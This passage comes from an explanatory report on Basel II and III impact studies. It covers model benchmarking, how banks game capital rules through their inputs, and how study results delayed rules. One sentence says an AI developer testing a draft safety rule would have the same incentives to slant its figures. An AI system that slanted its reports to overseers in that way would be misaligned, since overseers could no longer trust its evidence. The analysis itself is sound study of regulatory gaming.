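The Federal Reserve described two broad causes. First, banks were at different stages of preparation. The draft required estimates based on at least five to seven years of data that included a downturn, and many banks had shorter records. It also required estimates of loss given default for a bad period, but only a handful of banks had made them, and only for some portfolios. Even fewer had included the cost of recovering the money, and some had used accounting losses alone.

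The second cause was that the draft let banks use different methods. A bank could use its own loss records or outside data, and could choose which years to use. Not all banks adjusted for a downturn, and those that did defined it differently. Banks could also comply with internal ratings that followed the economy closely or hardly at all. These choices directly affect required capital, because the formula multiplies by the loss given default. Among the participants' loans to companies, banks and governments, a quarter of banks estimated this loss at 22% or less and a quarter at 39% or more. For the same borrower and the same probability of default, the higher figure requires about 1.8 times as much capital, although some of that gap will reflect better collateral at some banks.

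The first cause should fade as banks finish their systems, but the second will remain for as long as the rule permits the choice. The agencies could not say how much of the spread came from each.

The agencies also could not say whether the total was too high or too low, because their joint analysis was "inconclusive" on which errors were larger. Missing downturn estimates and short records probably made the requirement look too small. The economy was also strong in 2004, and the agencies estimated that requirements for some portfolios could move by 20% or more between the best and worst points of an economic cycle. But few banks could identify all the collateral and guarantees that would have reduced their requirements, and some had deliberately chosen cautious estimates where they lacked data.

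The FDIC thought the true requirement would be lower still. In an appendix to the testimony, it compared the losses banks had predicted for an average year with their actual losses. The banks predicted losses of 1.28% of their lending, while actual losses had averaged 0.55% a year over 1995 to 2004 and 0.93% over 1985 to 2004. The FDIC argued that banks could later justify much lower estimates, and so hold less capital. This argument is persuasive in direction, but its strength depends on the years used, because the predictions were 2.3 times the ten-year average and only 1.4 times the twenty-year average. The choice of data period, which had made the banks' answers differ, therefore also affected the FDIC's check on them.

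The FDIC's other test, which did not depend on loss estimates, used the leverage requirement in US law. This requirement compares a bank's core capital with its total assets and ignores risk weights. If the 26 participants had held only the core capital that Basel II's formulas required for a bank to count as well capitalised, 17 would have been undercapitalised by the leverage measure, compared with three under the existing risk-based rules. The agencies kept the leverage requirement when they announced a slower timetable in September 2005.

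### Giving every bank the same case

The work after QIS 4 suggests a general procedure for any rule whose result depends on who applies it. The regulator gives several assessors the same case, measures how much their answers differ, traces the differences to particular choices, and narrows the choices that the rule permits. The American agencies stopped after listing the causes of the differences. The Basel Committee later ran benchmarking exercises, in which several firms assess an identical case, and went on to change the rules.

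The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)*, published in July 2013, reports the results of the committee's first such exercise on lending, in which 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions took part. By then large banks were using their own estimates to set real capital requirements, so unfinished systems could explain less of the difference between banks' answers.

The committee drew up a list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each participating bank reported its probability of default for every listed borrower to which it had exposure, because banks were likely to take more care over estimates they were using. Those on the advanced approach also reported their loss given default estimates. To keep the loans comparable, most questions assumed an ordinary loan without collateral. The committee generally analysed only borrowers that at least four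 banks had rated.

Choosing borrowers that many banks had in common made the comparison possible but reduced its coverage. The list covered about 44% of the participants' lending to governments, on average, and less than 10% of their lending to companies. It also favoured large, well-known borrowers that rarely default.

Trading books were easier to standardise, because a supervisor can give every bank the same hypothetical portfolio. In the first round, covered in the Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk*, 15 banks calculated the risk of 26 portfolios. The second round, covered in the Committee's December 2013 *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* report, had 17 banks and 42 portfolios, including complex ones. Because the banks did not have to own the positions, the results showed how much their models could differ,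 but the effect on their actual capital requirements could be larger or smaller.

### How far apart the answers were

The banks largely agreed about which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were. For many government borrowers, the middle half of the banks' estimates of loss given default spanned a range 25 to 35 percentage points wide.

To show what this meant for a whole bank, the committee used the median bank's weights to recalculate each participant's capital ratio, which is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank has 100 of capital and 1,000 of risk-weighted assets, so its ratio is 10%. Loans to governments, banks and large companies account for 400 of the 1,000, and the bank's weights for these borrowers are 20% below the median. At median weights, the 400 becomes 500 (400 ÷ 0.8), total risk-weighted assets rise to 1,100, and the ratio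 falls to 9.1%.

Starting from 10%, 22 of the 32 banks stayed within one percentage point. The largest changes were a fall of 2.2 points and a rise of 1.8. These figures are rough because the Basel Committee assumed that each bank treated all its loans in those three categories like the ones on the list, and that the rest of its lending was average. If a bank's other lending differed from the median in the same way, the effect would be much larger.

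The committee also found that up to three quarters of the variation in average risk weights for lending came from differences in what banks held. In QIS 4, the agencies thought that differences in method mattered more, probably because the two studies measured different things. Average risk weights differ a great deal between a mortgage lender and a bank that lends to companies, even under Basel I. QIS 4 looked at the change from the old rules to the new ones at each bank, which removes some of that difference.

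In the second trading exercise, the Basel Committee compared banks' requirements for its two most diversified portfolios, which most resembled a real trading book. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the mean, was 24% to 30% of the mean. Requirements for individual positions sometimes varied much more, but some of the differences cancelled out when banks combined the positions.

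Banks' models also disagreed about how much to reduce capital requirements when positions were combined. Losses on one holding often coincide with gains on another, so a model requires less capital for a portfolio than for its parts added together. For the largest portfolio, this reduction ranged from 60% at one bank to 87% at another. If the parts required 100 in total, the first bank's model would require 40 for the portfolio and the second's would require 13.

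### Tracing the spread to its causes

QIS 2.5 had tested several changes at once, so it could not show what each contributed. In the 2013 lending exercise, the committee changed one input at a time. It replaced every bank's probability of default with the median estimate for that borrower, kept the banks' own loss estimates, and measured the spread again. It then used the median loss estimates with the banks' own probabilities of default. The table gives the standard deviation of the banks' typical differences from the median risk weight.

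| Borrowers | As reported | Same probability of default for all banks | Same loss given default for all banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 110% | 57% | 31% |
| Banks | 43% | 31% | 24% |
| Companies | 22% | 16% | 14% |

Giving every bank the same loss given default reduced the spread more in every category. This is because large banks and rich governments hardly ever default, so lenders have few cases from which to learn how much they would lose. Many banks used one figure for nearly all borrowers of a type, and the figure differed from bank to bank.

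Supervisors visited 12 of the banks to ask about the results. Some of the outliers had applied data on medium-sized companies to large, safe ones. Others had adjusted their estimates by expert judgement because they lacked data. A Basel Committee survey also found differences in national rules. For loans to households, about half of the jurisdictions used their discretion to count a borrower as in default later than the standard 90 days, in some cases as late as 180 days. Banks in two countries could therefore report different default rates for identical borrowers while both followed the rules.

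For trading, the committee had each bank's daily profits and losses on the test portfolios, so it could recalculate a common risk measure called value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example 1% of the time. When the committee used the same length of data, percentile method and way of converting one-day losses into ten-day losses for every bank, the spread fell by about a third. The remaining two thirds came from differences in how banks had calculated the profits and losses themselves.

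None of this shows which bank was right. The committee acknowledged that nobody knows the true level of risk, and that two banks could agree because both had made faulty estimates. Comparing estimates with what later happened provides a partial check. The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016), which covered 35 banks, did this for loans to households and small firms. Such lending is mostly local, so a common list of borrowers would have been of little use. On average, estimated probabilities of default were reasonably close to actual default rates. The match was weaker for loss given default, and much more variable at individual banks.

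### Narrowing the choices

Stefan Ingves, the Basel Committee's chairman, said in *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) that supervisors and banks were already using the banks' relative positions to improve consistency. The committee also considered more guidance, fewer national options, and fixed values or minimums for some estimates. But it worried about taking consistency too far. If all banks modelled risk in the same way, they might all react to a shock in the same way and make it worse. And if supervisors published a typical estimate, cautious banks might lower theirs to match it, which would narrow the spread but reduce total capital.

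For trading, the committee's October 2013 draft fixed several modelling settings, including the data period and how banks weight their observations. The Basel Committee's *Analysis of the trading book hypothetical portfolio exercise* (2014) then used the same method to assess the draft's proposed models on test portfolios, alongside the committee's regular collection of data on banks' real books. A regulator can thus benchmark a rule while it is still a draft, whereas the American agencies had used benchmarking only as a follow-up.

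The largest changes came in December 2017. The Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017) standard cited the committee's own analyses, which had found a "worrying degree of variability" in banks' calculations. According to the committee's summary, *Finalising Basel III* (2017), banks may no longer use their own estimates of loss given default for loans to financial institutions or to companies in groups with revenue above €500 million. These are mostly the low-default borrowers for which the 2013 exercise had found little evidence to support the estimates. Where banks may still use their own estimates, the rules set minimum values. The committee also abolished internal models for operational risk.

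It also introduced an output floor, which stops a bank's models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standardised approaches produce. If the standardised result is 1,000 and the models give 600, the bank must use 725. The floor works only because supervisors set the standardised weights. In the 2013 trading exercise, the committee had found that an existing floor for some complex credit products varied more than the models it was supposed to limit, because banks calculated the floor with their own models.

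### Repeating the test every year

EU law now requires annual benchmarking of banks' models. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates bank supervisors, publishes the results. The EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers 43 banks, every EU banking group that uses internal models for market risk. It measures the spread by how far apart the 25th and 75th percentiles are:

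dispersion = (75th percentile − 25th percentile) ÷ (75th percentile + 25th percentile)

If a quarter of banks report 86 or less and a quarter report 114 or more, dispersion is 14%. Of the three measures in the table, stressed value at risk uses data from a period of market turmoil, and the incremental risk charge covers defaults and downgrades in the trading book.

| Average dispersion | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
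|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk | 18% | 27% | 21% | 16% | 14% | 14% |
| Stressed value at risk | 29% | 31% | 28% | 21% | 21% | 27% |
| Incremental risk charge | 49% | 43% | 45% | 42% | 44% | 43% |

Banks' estimates of value at risk have converged, though the improvement since 2021 looks larger than it is because that year was unusually bad. Dispersion in the incremental risk charge has hardly changed since 2021. It is 43%, which means a bank at the 75th percentile reports about two and a half times as much risk as one at the 25th for the same holdings. Stressed value at risk varies partly because each bank may choose its own period of turmoil, and the EBA found less dispersion among banks that had chosen 2008 to 2009.

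The EBA cannot show how much of the convergence its exercises caused, because banks' data also improved and market conditions can affect the results. The cause is clearer for foreign exchange. Banks report the current value of each test instrument, which should be nearly identical across banks. For foreign exchange, dispersion in these values rose from 3% in 2022 to 19% in 2024, then fell back to 3% in 2025, mainly because the EBA clarified how banks should record one type of contract. The apparent disagreement had come largely from the test's instructions, which a regulator needs to check before it blames the models.

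Banks can get different results even when supervisors write the formula. In its summary of the 2025 exercises, the EBA (2026) reported average dispersion of 8% for the main part of the new standardised approach to market risk. Banks differed in how they converted currencies and assigned shares to industry sectors.

Each year the EBA sends national supervisors a list of outlier banks, and the supervisors ask those banks for an explanation. In 2025, banks and supervisors satisfactorily explained most of the deviations and left a small number for further work.

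Lending has changed more slowly. The EBA's *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) found that the spread in banks' estimates of the probability of default narrowed for some types of loan between 2015 and 2024, while the spread in loss given default showed no clear trend. In 2016 the EBA began a programme of common definitions and modelling guidelines to reduce these differences. In September 2025, some banks were still changing important models to comply.

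## What impact studies show about gaming, and what they miss

A benchmarking exercise can show that one bank's risk estimate for a loan is far below other banks' estimates. The bank may know something about the borrower that the others do not, it may have made a mistake, or it may have picked the method that gave the lowest capital requirement. Gaming a rule, which is usually legal, unlike fraud, means using the choices the rule permits to lower a firm's requirement without lowering its risk.

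The Basel impact studies found plenty of room for gaming. In QIS 4, banks applying the same draft rules to the same hypothetical mortgage assigned it risk weights ranging from 5% to 80%. But a bank's answers in a study did not change how much capital it had to hold, so the studies did not show how banks would use that room once a low estimate saved them money. Most of the direct evidence of gaming comes from after the rules took effect.

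### Four ways to game a capital rule

The simplest way for a bank to game capital rules is to choose favourable inputs. On the November 2001 curve, a loan of 100 to a company with a 1% probability of default needed 8.0 of capital, and one to a company with a 0.5% probability needed 5.9, so a bank that could justify the lower estimate would hold 2.1 less. Lowering the estimate of loss given default reduces the requirement even more directly, because the formula multiplies by it. Sir George Mathewson, chairman of the Royal Bank of Scotland, warned before the rules were final that cutting loss estimates by 10% would reduce a bank's requirement by more than 10%, as Institutional Investor reported. A bank can lower its estimates without inventing anything, by choosing which years of data to use or which costs to count.

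Banks can also move business across a boundary in the rule. Basel I required 8% capital against loans to strong and weak companies alike, so banks sold the better loans to investors as securities and kept the worse ones. Suppose a bank has lent 100 to strong companies, which default at 0.1% a year, and 100 to weak ones, which default at 2%, and it loses half of each defaulted loan. It needs 16 of capital and expects to lose 1.05 a year. Selling all the strong loans halves its capital requirement to 8 but cuts its expected losses by only about 5%, to 1.00.

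An impact study takes the loan book as it stands, so it cannot measure how banks would rearrange their lending in response to a new rule. In its *QIS Frequently Asked Questions* (2002), issued during QIS 3, the Basel Committee told banks to keep each loan in the same portfolio under every approach so that the results were easier to analyse. That was sensible for measuring the draft's effect on existing loans, but it ruled out any measurement of the banks' response.

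A third possibility is selective participation. When a rule offers a choice of approaches, the banks that adopt an approach are those that gain from it. Banks can be similarly selective about what they include in a study. In QIS 3, the Basel Committee let some banks leave out up to 20% of their assets if the rest were representative. Suppose the draft would lower a bank's requirement by 5% on four fifths of its book and raise it by 45% on the remaining fifth. The true effect is a 5% rise, but a bank that leaves out that fifth reports a 5% fall. Supervisors could challenge the omission, but the bank knew its own book better than they did.

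Finally, a bank can slant its answers to the study to win a softer rule. Although a bank gains from reporting low risk once a rule binds, it gains from reporting high risk while the rule is still a draft, because the regulator may then lower the requirements.

Both biases lower the final requirement. Suppose the regulator wants a requirement of 80, and the draft formula would produce that from honest estimates. In the study, banks overstate their losses by 10%, so the draft appears to require 88. The regulator multiplies the formula by 0.91 to bring the result back to 80. When the rule takes effect, banks understate their losses by 10%, which would give 72 under the original formula but gives about 65 under the reduced one, 18% below the target. An AI developer testing a draft safety rule would have the same two incentives.

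### German banks and the same borrower

The cleanest evidence on favourable inputs comes from Germany, because its supervisors phased in Basel II. From 2007 they approved each bank's models one portfolio at a time, over as long as five years. While a portfolio waited for approval, the bank still estimated its borrowers' probabilities of default, but those estimates did not affect its capital. So two banks could lend to the same company in the same year and both estimate its chance of defaulting within a year, but only one would save money from a low estimate.

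Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared banks' estimates of the probability of default, using the German central bank's register of loans of €1.5 million or more. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 had chosen to use their own models to set capital. For the same company in the same year, estimates used to set capital were 22% to 29% lower than estimates that were not. At the median probability of default, 0.38%, that meant 12.5% to 17.5% less capital.

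They also compared the estimates with what happened. The table covers the part of each loan that had no collateral.

| Reported probability of default | Actual default rate, as a multiple of the reported one | Capital per 100 lent, from reported figures | Capital per 100 lent, from actual default rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
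| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

Using actual default rates would have raised the banks' requirement on these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. This figure is weaker evidence of gaming than the comparison of pairs. Even an honest lender that makes random errors will find that the loans it rated safest default more often than it expected, because its overly optimistic ratings end up in that group. But random error alone would also make the loans rated riskiest default less often than expected, and the banks' riskiest loans defaulted slightly more often. The data cover 2008 to 2012, which includes a recession, but the underestimate appeared in every year.

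Banks do not seem to have lowered their estimates for existing loans, since a company's estimate did not change much when its loan moved to the new approach. The error was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. A supervisor could easily have spotted a changed estimate on an existing loan, but on a new loan a bank can give less weight to a bad impression of the company's management.

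A more innocent explanation is that the most optimistic bank tends to win the loan, so the register fills up with optimistic estimates even if no bank is trying to reduce its capital requirement. Behn and colleagues accept that this may happen, but they respond that banks charged interest rates on these loans at least as high as on comparable loans outside the new approach. An optimistic lender would charge less. The banks seem to have priced in risk that they did not report, although the researchers do not allege fraud and had to infer the rates from repayments and company accounts.

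### Thinly capitalised banks

A bank close to its minimum capital requirement gains most from lowering it, so gaming should be more common among banks with little capital to spare. Plosser and Santos tested this in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), using quarterly estimates that 15 banks made between 2010 and 2013 for 14,870 large American loans, each shared by several banks. They compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan. One bank's estimated probabilities of default averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

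Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. When a bank's core capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates were 0.07 percentage points lower on average, on loans whose typical probability of default was 0.7%. Across whole portfolios, the gap between banks with little capital and banks with plenty reached one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by a third.

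Bolder banks may hold less capital and honestly see less risk. To allow for this, Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, and still found a link between low capital and low risk estimates. They also found that low-capital banks' estimates explained the interest rates those banks charged less well, as if the banks had used information in pricing that they left out of their reports. The study covers only 15 banks, and it compares their estimates with one another rather than with later defaults, so it cannot show which estimates were right.

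Some of the 15 banks were still in a parallel run, calculating capital requirements under the new rules while bound only by the old ones. Plosser and Santos argue that these banks already had a reason to build models that would later produce low requirements. If so, gaming can begin before a rule binds, and an impact study held late in the process may collect estimates from models that banks built with low requirements in mind.

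The German and American researchers disagree about where the bias should be largest, though both started from the same risk-weight curve. Behn and colleagues expected it among the safest borrowers, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital. Plosser and Santos expected it among riskier borrowers, where a bank needs a bigger cut to save the same amount. Each team found the pattern it expected, but because the theory can predict either pattern, finding one of them adds little support for it. The link with thin capital is better evidence, because both teams predicted it in the same direction and found it.

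A bank's trading estimates can be checked sooner than its lending estimates, because they can be compared with the next day's results. If a bank estimates its value at risk accurately at the 99% level, its losses should exceed that figure on about one trading day in a hundred. This should hold however much risk the bank takes, since a bank that takes more risk should report a larger figure. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate bank's losses should exceed its estimate an average of 0.63 times a quarter.

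Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected these breaches from the filings of 16 large banks from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter, close to what accurate models would produce, but the average was 0.09 before the crisis and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter.

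Badly prepared banks could have lost capital in the crisis just as their models failed, without any gaming. To test for gaming, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules. Supervisors counted a bank's breaches over the past year, and a fifth breach brought closer scrutiny and a higher multiplier in its capital requirement. A bank that had just crossed the threshold had already incurred much of this penalty, so it had less to lose from further breaches. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. This suggests gaming but doesn't prove it, because a bank with a poor model is more likely both to reach five breaches and to keep having them. However, the link between low equity and later breaches remained when the researchers controlled for a bank's earlier breaches.

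### How much of the fall in risk weights was gaming?

The Basel Committee had intended the advanced methods to lower requirements a little, so a fall in a bank's requirements after it adopted them is not by itself evidence of gaming. To try to explain the fall, Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, followed 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. They found that the ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets dropped by 0.029 once supervisors approved a bank's models. For the average bank, that was a drop from 0.515 to 0.486, which raised its capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% without any new capital.

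They considered four explanations for the fall: banks might have moved into safer assets, measured risk more accurately, used faulty models, or manipulated the weights. Their evidence for manipulation was that the fall was larger at weakly capitalised banks and in countries where supervisors oversaw many banks that used their own models, and smaller where the law held external auditors more strictly to account. Honest modelling errors would not obviously vary with supervision.

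But when they controlled for the types of loan that banks held, data gaps cut the sample to 148 observations and the overall effect was no longer statistically significant. The effect remained at the weakly capitalised banks, and the overall effect returned when they dropped the controls for each year. Safer lending may therefore account for some of the fall. In another test, weakly capitalised banks did not report more bad loans after approval, which could mean that their models worked well or that they were slow to admit that loans had gone bad.

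Settings such as data length helped cause the spread in the Basel Committee's 2013 trading exercise, which measured how much room banks had for gaming. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, gives more direct evidence of how banks used that room. It uses hand-collected disclosures of such settings and finds that banks with low equity chose the less conservative ones.

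Banks can also raise their capital ratios by changing how they count their capital. In 2011 the European Banking Authority required large banks to reach a higher capital ratio. Mosk, Ongena and colleagues found in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* that banks responded partly by making smaller deductions from their regulatory capital, without raising their equity to match or reducing their risk. The practice varied widely between countries, which suggests that some national authorities tolerated it. Supervisors that want their own banks to look strong can't be relied on to check the banks' figures.

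Some researchers see less gaming in the evidence. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent*, looked at nine large American banks and found wide differences in their estimates for shared loans, but only a few banks whose probabilities of default were consistently high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, attribute banks' disagreement over shared loans partly to differences in their models and private information, as well as to incentives. The consultancy Copenhagen Economics goes further in a 2022 paper, which the Association of German Banks put on its website, and says that international bodies have found no bias towards low requirements.

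These findings are compatible with gaming by a minority of banks. Honest disagreement can account for most of the spread even if the banks with the least capital, which most need accurate requirements, lean towards low estimates. The German pairs make it hard to claim that there is no bias at all. Mariathasan and Merrouche report in *Capital adequacy and hidden risk* that, in an early European Banking Authority review of 89 banks, fundamentals such as the mix of assets could not explain almost 30% of the variation in risk weights. Gaming can account for only part of that remainder, which also includes mistakes and differences of method.

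### Did banks slant their answers to the studies?

Direct evidence that banks slanted their QIS returns is scarce, though they had a motive. A senior risk officer at a large American bank told Institutional Investor in 2003, "If we're going to implement Basel, we want to have lower capital." Others told the magazine that they expected to spend $50 million to $100 million on compliance. But the known errors in the returns have more ordinary explanations, such as missed collateral and cautious estimates. These errors made the draft look more expensive than it was, as slanting would have.

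The results do not fit a concerted campaign either. Banks' returns in QIS 2 showed large increases in required capital, and the committee then lowered the formula's requirements. But the published curve was plainly steep, so banks had no need to exaggerate. In QIS 4, American banks reported a large fall in their requirement, and the agencies slowed the timetable. Banks seeking a softer rule would have done better to report a rise.

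The nearest documented case to gaming is a lobby group's forecast. The Institute of International Finance, which represents large banks, predicted severe economic damage from Basel III. Senior regulators replied that its assumptions put the estimates at the upper limit of the possible effects, according to Central Banking's *Regulators hit back at IIF's doom-laden predictions of Basel III impact*. Regulators would find it harder to dismiss the data a bank submits to an impact study as a set of assumptions. That data is also harder to slant, because the bank submits it line by line to the supervisor who will later approve its models. A supervisor could test for slanting by comparing a bank's estimates in the study with those it used for the same loans once the estimates determined its capital requirements.

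### Lobbying over the numbers

Banks could influence the calibration without distorting their returns, by openly arguing for lower numbers. In January 2001 the Basel Committee proposed a charge for operational risk equal to 20% of a bank's existing minimum capital. After the industry protested, it lowered the proposed charge to 12%, as PLANSPONSOR's *Basel Committee Backs Off Capital Standard Proposal* (2001) reported that October. The committee noted that banks already insured against operational risk, which was also true when it proposed 20%.

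Pressure and evidence reached the committee together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to such a change. Hundreds of comment letters arrived around the end of May 2001, while the committee was collecting the QIS 2 results. American Banker reported that on 25 June the committee announced it expected to reduce the requirements under the foundation approach, citing the evidence so far, including a first look at the comments.

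Political scientists have disagreed about whether the Basel Committee was captured, meaning that it had come to serve the banks it was supposed to regulate. *From failure to failure* (Lall, 2012) argues that it was, because large international banks reached the committee while it was still setting its agenda, and rivals that arrived later found the main choices already made. *Transnational regulatory capture* (Young, 2012) tested the idea on Basel II using archives and interviews with participants, and found that lobbyists had remarkable access to the committee but that this access did not always give them influence.

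Daniel Tarullo, a lawyer who later became a Federal Reserve governor, published a history of the negotiations in 2008. Mariathasan and Merrouche cite it on the banking lobby's influence, but note that some of the committee's early drafts would have raised requirements. A committee captured by the banks would be unlikely to start by proposing an increase, but the later retreat is consistent with successful lobbying.

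The treatment of expected losses is a better test because the banks' argument can be separated from its effect on total capital requirements. In 2001 banks objected that the draft counted these losses twice, since provisions and loan pricing already covered them. The committee accepted this in 2003, then used the 1.06 scaling factor to reverse most of the resulting drop in required capital. When QIS 5 later showed requirements falling anyway, the committee left the factor alone, which is easier to explain if it had become reluctant to upset the industry.

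The industry was also divided. Mortgage lenders stood to gain from Basel II and trading banks expected to lose, and an official told Institutional Investor that the committee was creating winners and losers. One regulator said that changing a single point could undo many other parts of the agreement. This limited what any one group could get, but it did not protect the overall capital requirement, since every bank preferred a lower one. Most banks wanted the clearest concession, the cut in the operational-risk charge.

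Impact studies make the results of lobbying easier to see, though they do not prevent it. Because the Basel Committee published the effect of each draft, outsiders can compare the numbers before and after a concession. The weakness is that the regulator gets the figures from the firms that want the concession.

### Limiting what gaming can save

The 72.5% output floor limits how much a bank can gain from gaming its models, but it does not detect the gaming. Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets are 1,000 under the standardised approach and 800 under honest models, so at 8% it needs 64 of capital. If it shades its estimates until the models give 600, it would need only 48 without the floor, saving 16. With the floor, it must use 725 and needs 58, saving 6.

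The floor also raises capital requirements for honest banks. A bank whose loans are safe enough to justify risk-weighted assets of 600 must still hold 58 in capital, which is 10 more than its risk requires. Copenhagen Economics makes this its main objection, arguing that for many EU banks the floor will widen the gap between probable losses and required capital. The floor does have this effect, but how much it matters depends on how many banks with very low figures deserve them, and the German default rates suggest that some do not. An impact study must also include the floor to measure its effect. QIS 3 left out Basel II's transitional floors of 90% and 80% of existing requirements, because the Basel Committee told banks to calculate as if the floors did not exist.

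The leverage ratio is a blunter limit that ignores how safe a bank says its loans are. Basel III requires core capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, so a bank with exposures of 1,000 needs 30. Mariathasan and Merrouche cite a theoretical model by the economist Jürg Blum in which such a requirement also makes banks report more honestly, because a false report lowers their required capital by less. Its drawback is the one that led regulators to replace Basel I. When the leverage ratio is the binding limit, a safe loan needs as much capital as a risky one, so the bank has a reason to prefer the risky one.

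Supervisors can also check the models directly. German supervisors approved a model only after the bank had used it internally for at least three years, and the bank then had to validate it every year. The underestimates still got through, partly because defaults are rare. A bank with 1,000 borrowers and an estimated default rate of 0.38% expects about four defaults a year. If the true rate is 0.5%, it should expect five. The estimate is 24% too low, about the size of the bias in Germany, but no supervisor could prove it from one year's defaults at one bank. Supervisors also examined models one at a time and could not see the interest rates on the loans.

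The European Central Bank responded in 2017 with a review of internal models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and around 100 staff. Some of this work can catch what individual checks miss, but Behn and colleagues doubt that more supervisors, or models written by supervisors, would solve the problem, because banks would adapt their lending to whatever the new model failed to measure.

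Penalties matter as well as detection. For trading, the extra capital charge arrives only after the breaches, and Begley and colleagues point out that a bank short of capital may prefer to hold less now and more later, when raising money is easier. For lending, Plosser and Santos note that the rules specified no penalty for a model that performed badly.

Repeat benchmarking helps when defaults are scarce, because a supervisor can compare ten banks' estimates for one company without waiting for it to default. But Plosser and Santos warn that banks that know they will be compared may report what they think the others will report. The estimates would then converge without becoming more accurate.

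The choice of test cases is also a problem. Plosser and Santos found that thinly capitalised banks understated risk less for companies with public shares, and Behn and colleagues found a smaller effect for companies with credit ratings. In both cases outsiders had something to check the bank's estimate against. The Basel Committee's 2013 exercise used a list of large, well-known borrowers, so it mostly tested banks on the loans they had least opportunity to game. A supervisor looking for gaming should add smaller private companies that only two or three banks know, even though fewer banks could then give estimates and each comparison would be less certain.

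## How study results moved deadlines

A regulator that gets an unwelcome result from an impact study can postpone the rule as well as recalibrate it. The Basel Committee first planned to introduce Basel II in 2004. Banks began using its simpler approaches around 2007 and the advanced ones a year later. American regulators postponed the rules further for their own banks.

### Basel II's moving date

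| When the committee announced it | Planned start | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2001 | 2004 | First plan |
| June 2001 | 2005 | Comment letters and early QIS 2 figures called for revisions |
| July 2002 | End of 2006 | The committee wanted to run QIS 3 and publish another draft first |
| May 2004 | End of 2006, or end of 2007 for the advanced approaches | The advanced approaches got an extra year for impact studies or parallel calculation |

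In December 2001 the committee decided to test a complete set of requirements before publishing another draft, and that test became QIS 3. The committee sent out the workbooks in October 2002 and published the results in May 2003, so the study took about seven months. The rules' start date moved back by more than seven months because the committee also had to fill gaps in the draft before the test, take comments afterwards and leave each country time to write the rules into law.

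The committee set a single international date before American regulators had drafted their own version of the rules, so American banks had to start building data systems for regulations that did not yet exist. Julie Williams, then acting Comptroller of the Currency, explained this drawback to Congress in *Testimony of Julie L. Williams* (2005).

### The American postponement

The four US agencies had planned to publish a proposal in mid-2005 and a final rule in mid-2006. Banks were to run the old and new rules in parallel from January 2007, and the new rules were to take effect in January 2008. The agencies ran QIS 4 because they did not trust the QIS 3 figures for American banks. According to Williams, parts of the draft were still unsettled during QIS 3, and banks had little idea what supervisors would expect.

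Banks sent in their QIS 4 returns by the end of January 2005. Agency staff spent most of February and March checking them bank by bank, and some banks had to resubmit large parts. Preliminary results showed total minimum capital falling by 17%, which the agencies later revised to 15.5%, and the results varied far more between banks than the agencies could explain. On 29 April the agencies announced that they would miss their mid-2005 date. Investment Executive reported that they kept the 2008 start for the time being but warned that it might move, and encouraged banks to carry on preparing.

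The agencies wanted time to find out which of several explanations for the results was right, because each called for a different response. If the banks' loans really differed that much in risk, the draft rule was working. If the study was too rough, or the banks' systems were unfinished, the agencies needed better data. If the formulas were at fault, they had to change the rule. Williams called postponement "the only responsible course of action available to us", but acknowledged that banks had already invested in Basel II, needed certainty about the details, and feared losing ground to foreign competitors that might adopt it sooner.

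On 30 September 2005 the agencies announced a new plan, which Eubanks described for Congress in *The Basel Accords* (2006). The parallel run would start in January 2008, a year later than previously planned, and the new rules would start to set capital requirements in January 2009. For at least the first three years, a transitional floor would limit how far each bank's requirement could fall below its level under the old rules, to 5% in 2009, 10% in 2010 and 15% in 2011.

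### Parallel runs and floors

A parallel run is in effect a longer impact study. Banks calculate with the systems they will rely on, whereas many of those systems were unfinished during QIS 4. After the parallel run, a floor limits the harm if the binding rule is still badly calibrated.

The Basel Committee had set its own transitional floors. Under the advanced approaches, a bank's requirement could not fall below 90% of the old level in 2008 or 80% in 2009. The table uses the example of a bank whose requirement is 100 under the old rules and 74 under the new formulas, the median result in QIS 4.

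| Year | Basel Committee's plan | US plan of September 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 100 (parallel run) | 100 |
| 2008 | 90 | 100 (parallel run) |
| 2009 | 80 | 95 |
| 2010 | 74 | 90 |
| 2011 | 74 | 85 |

The American floors would have limited the fall in this bank's required capital for years, but they would have had much less effect on the total. QIS 4 showed a fall of 15.5% across all participants, so by 2011 a floor of 85% would have allowed nearly all of that fall at a bank with the average result. A floor also doesn't limit reductions after it expires.

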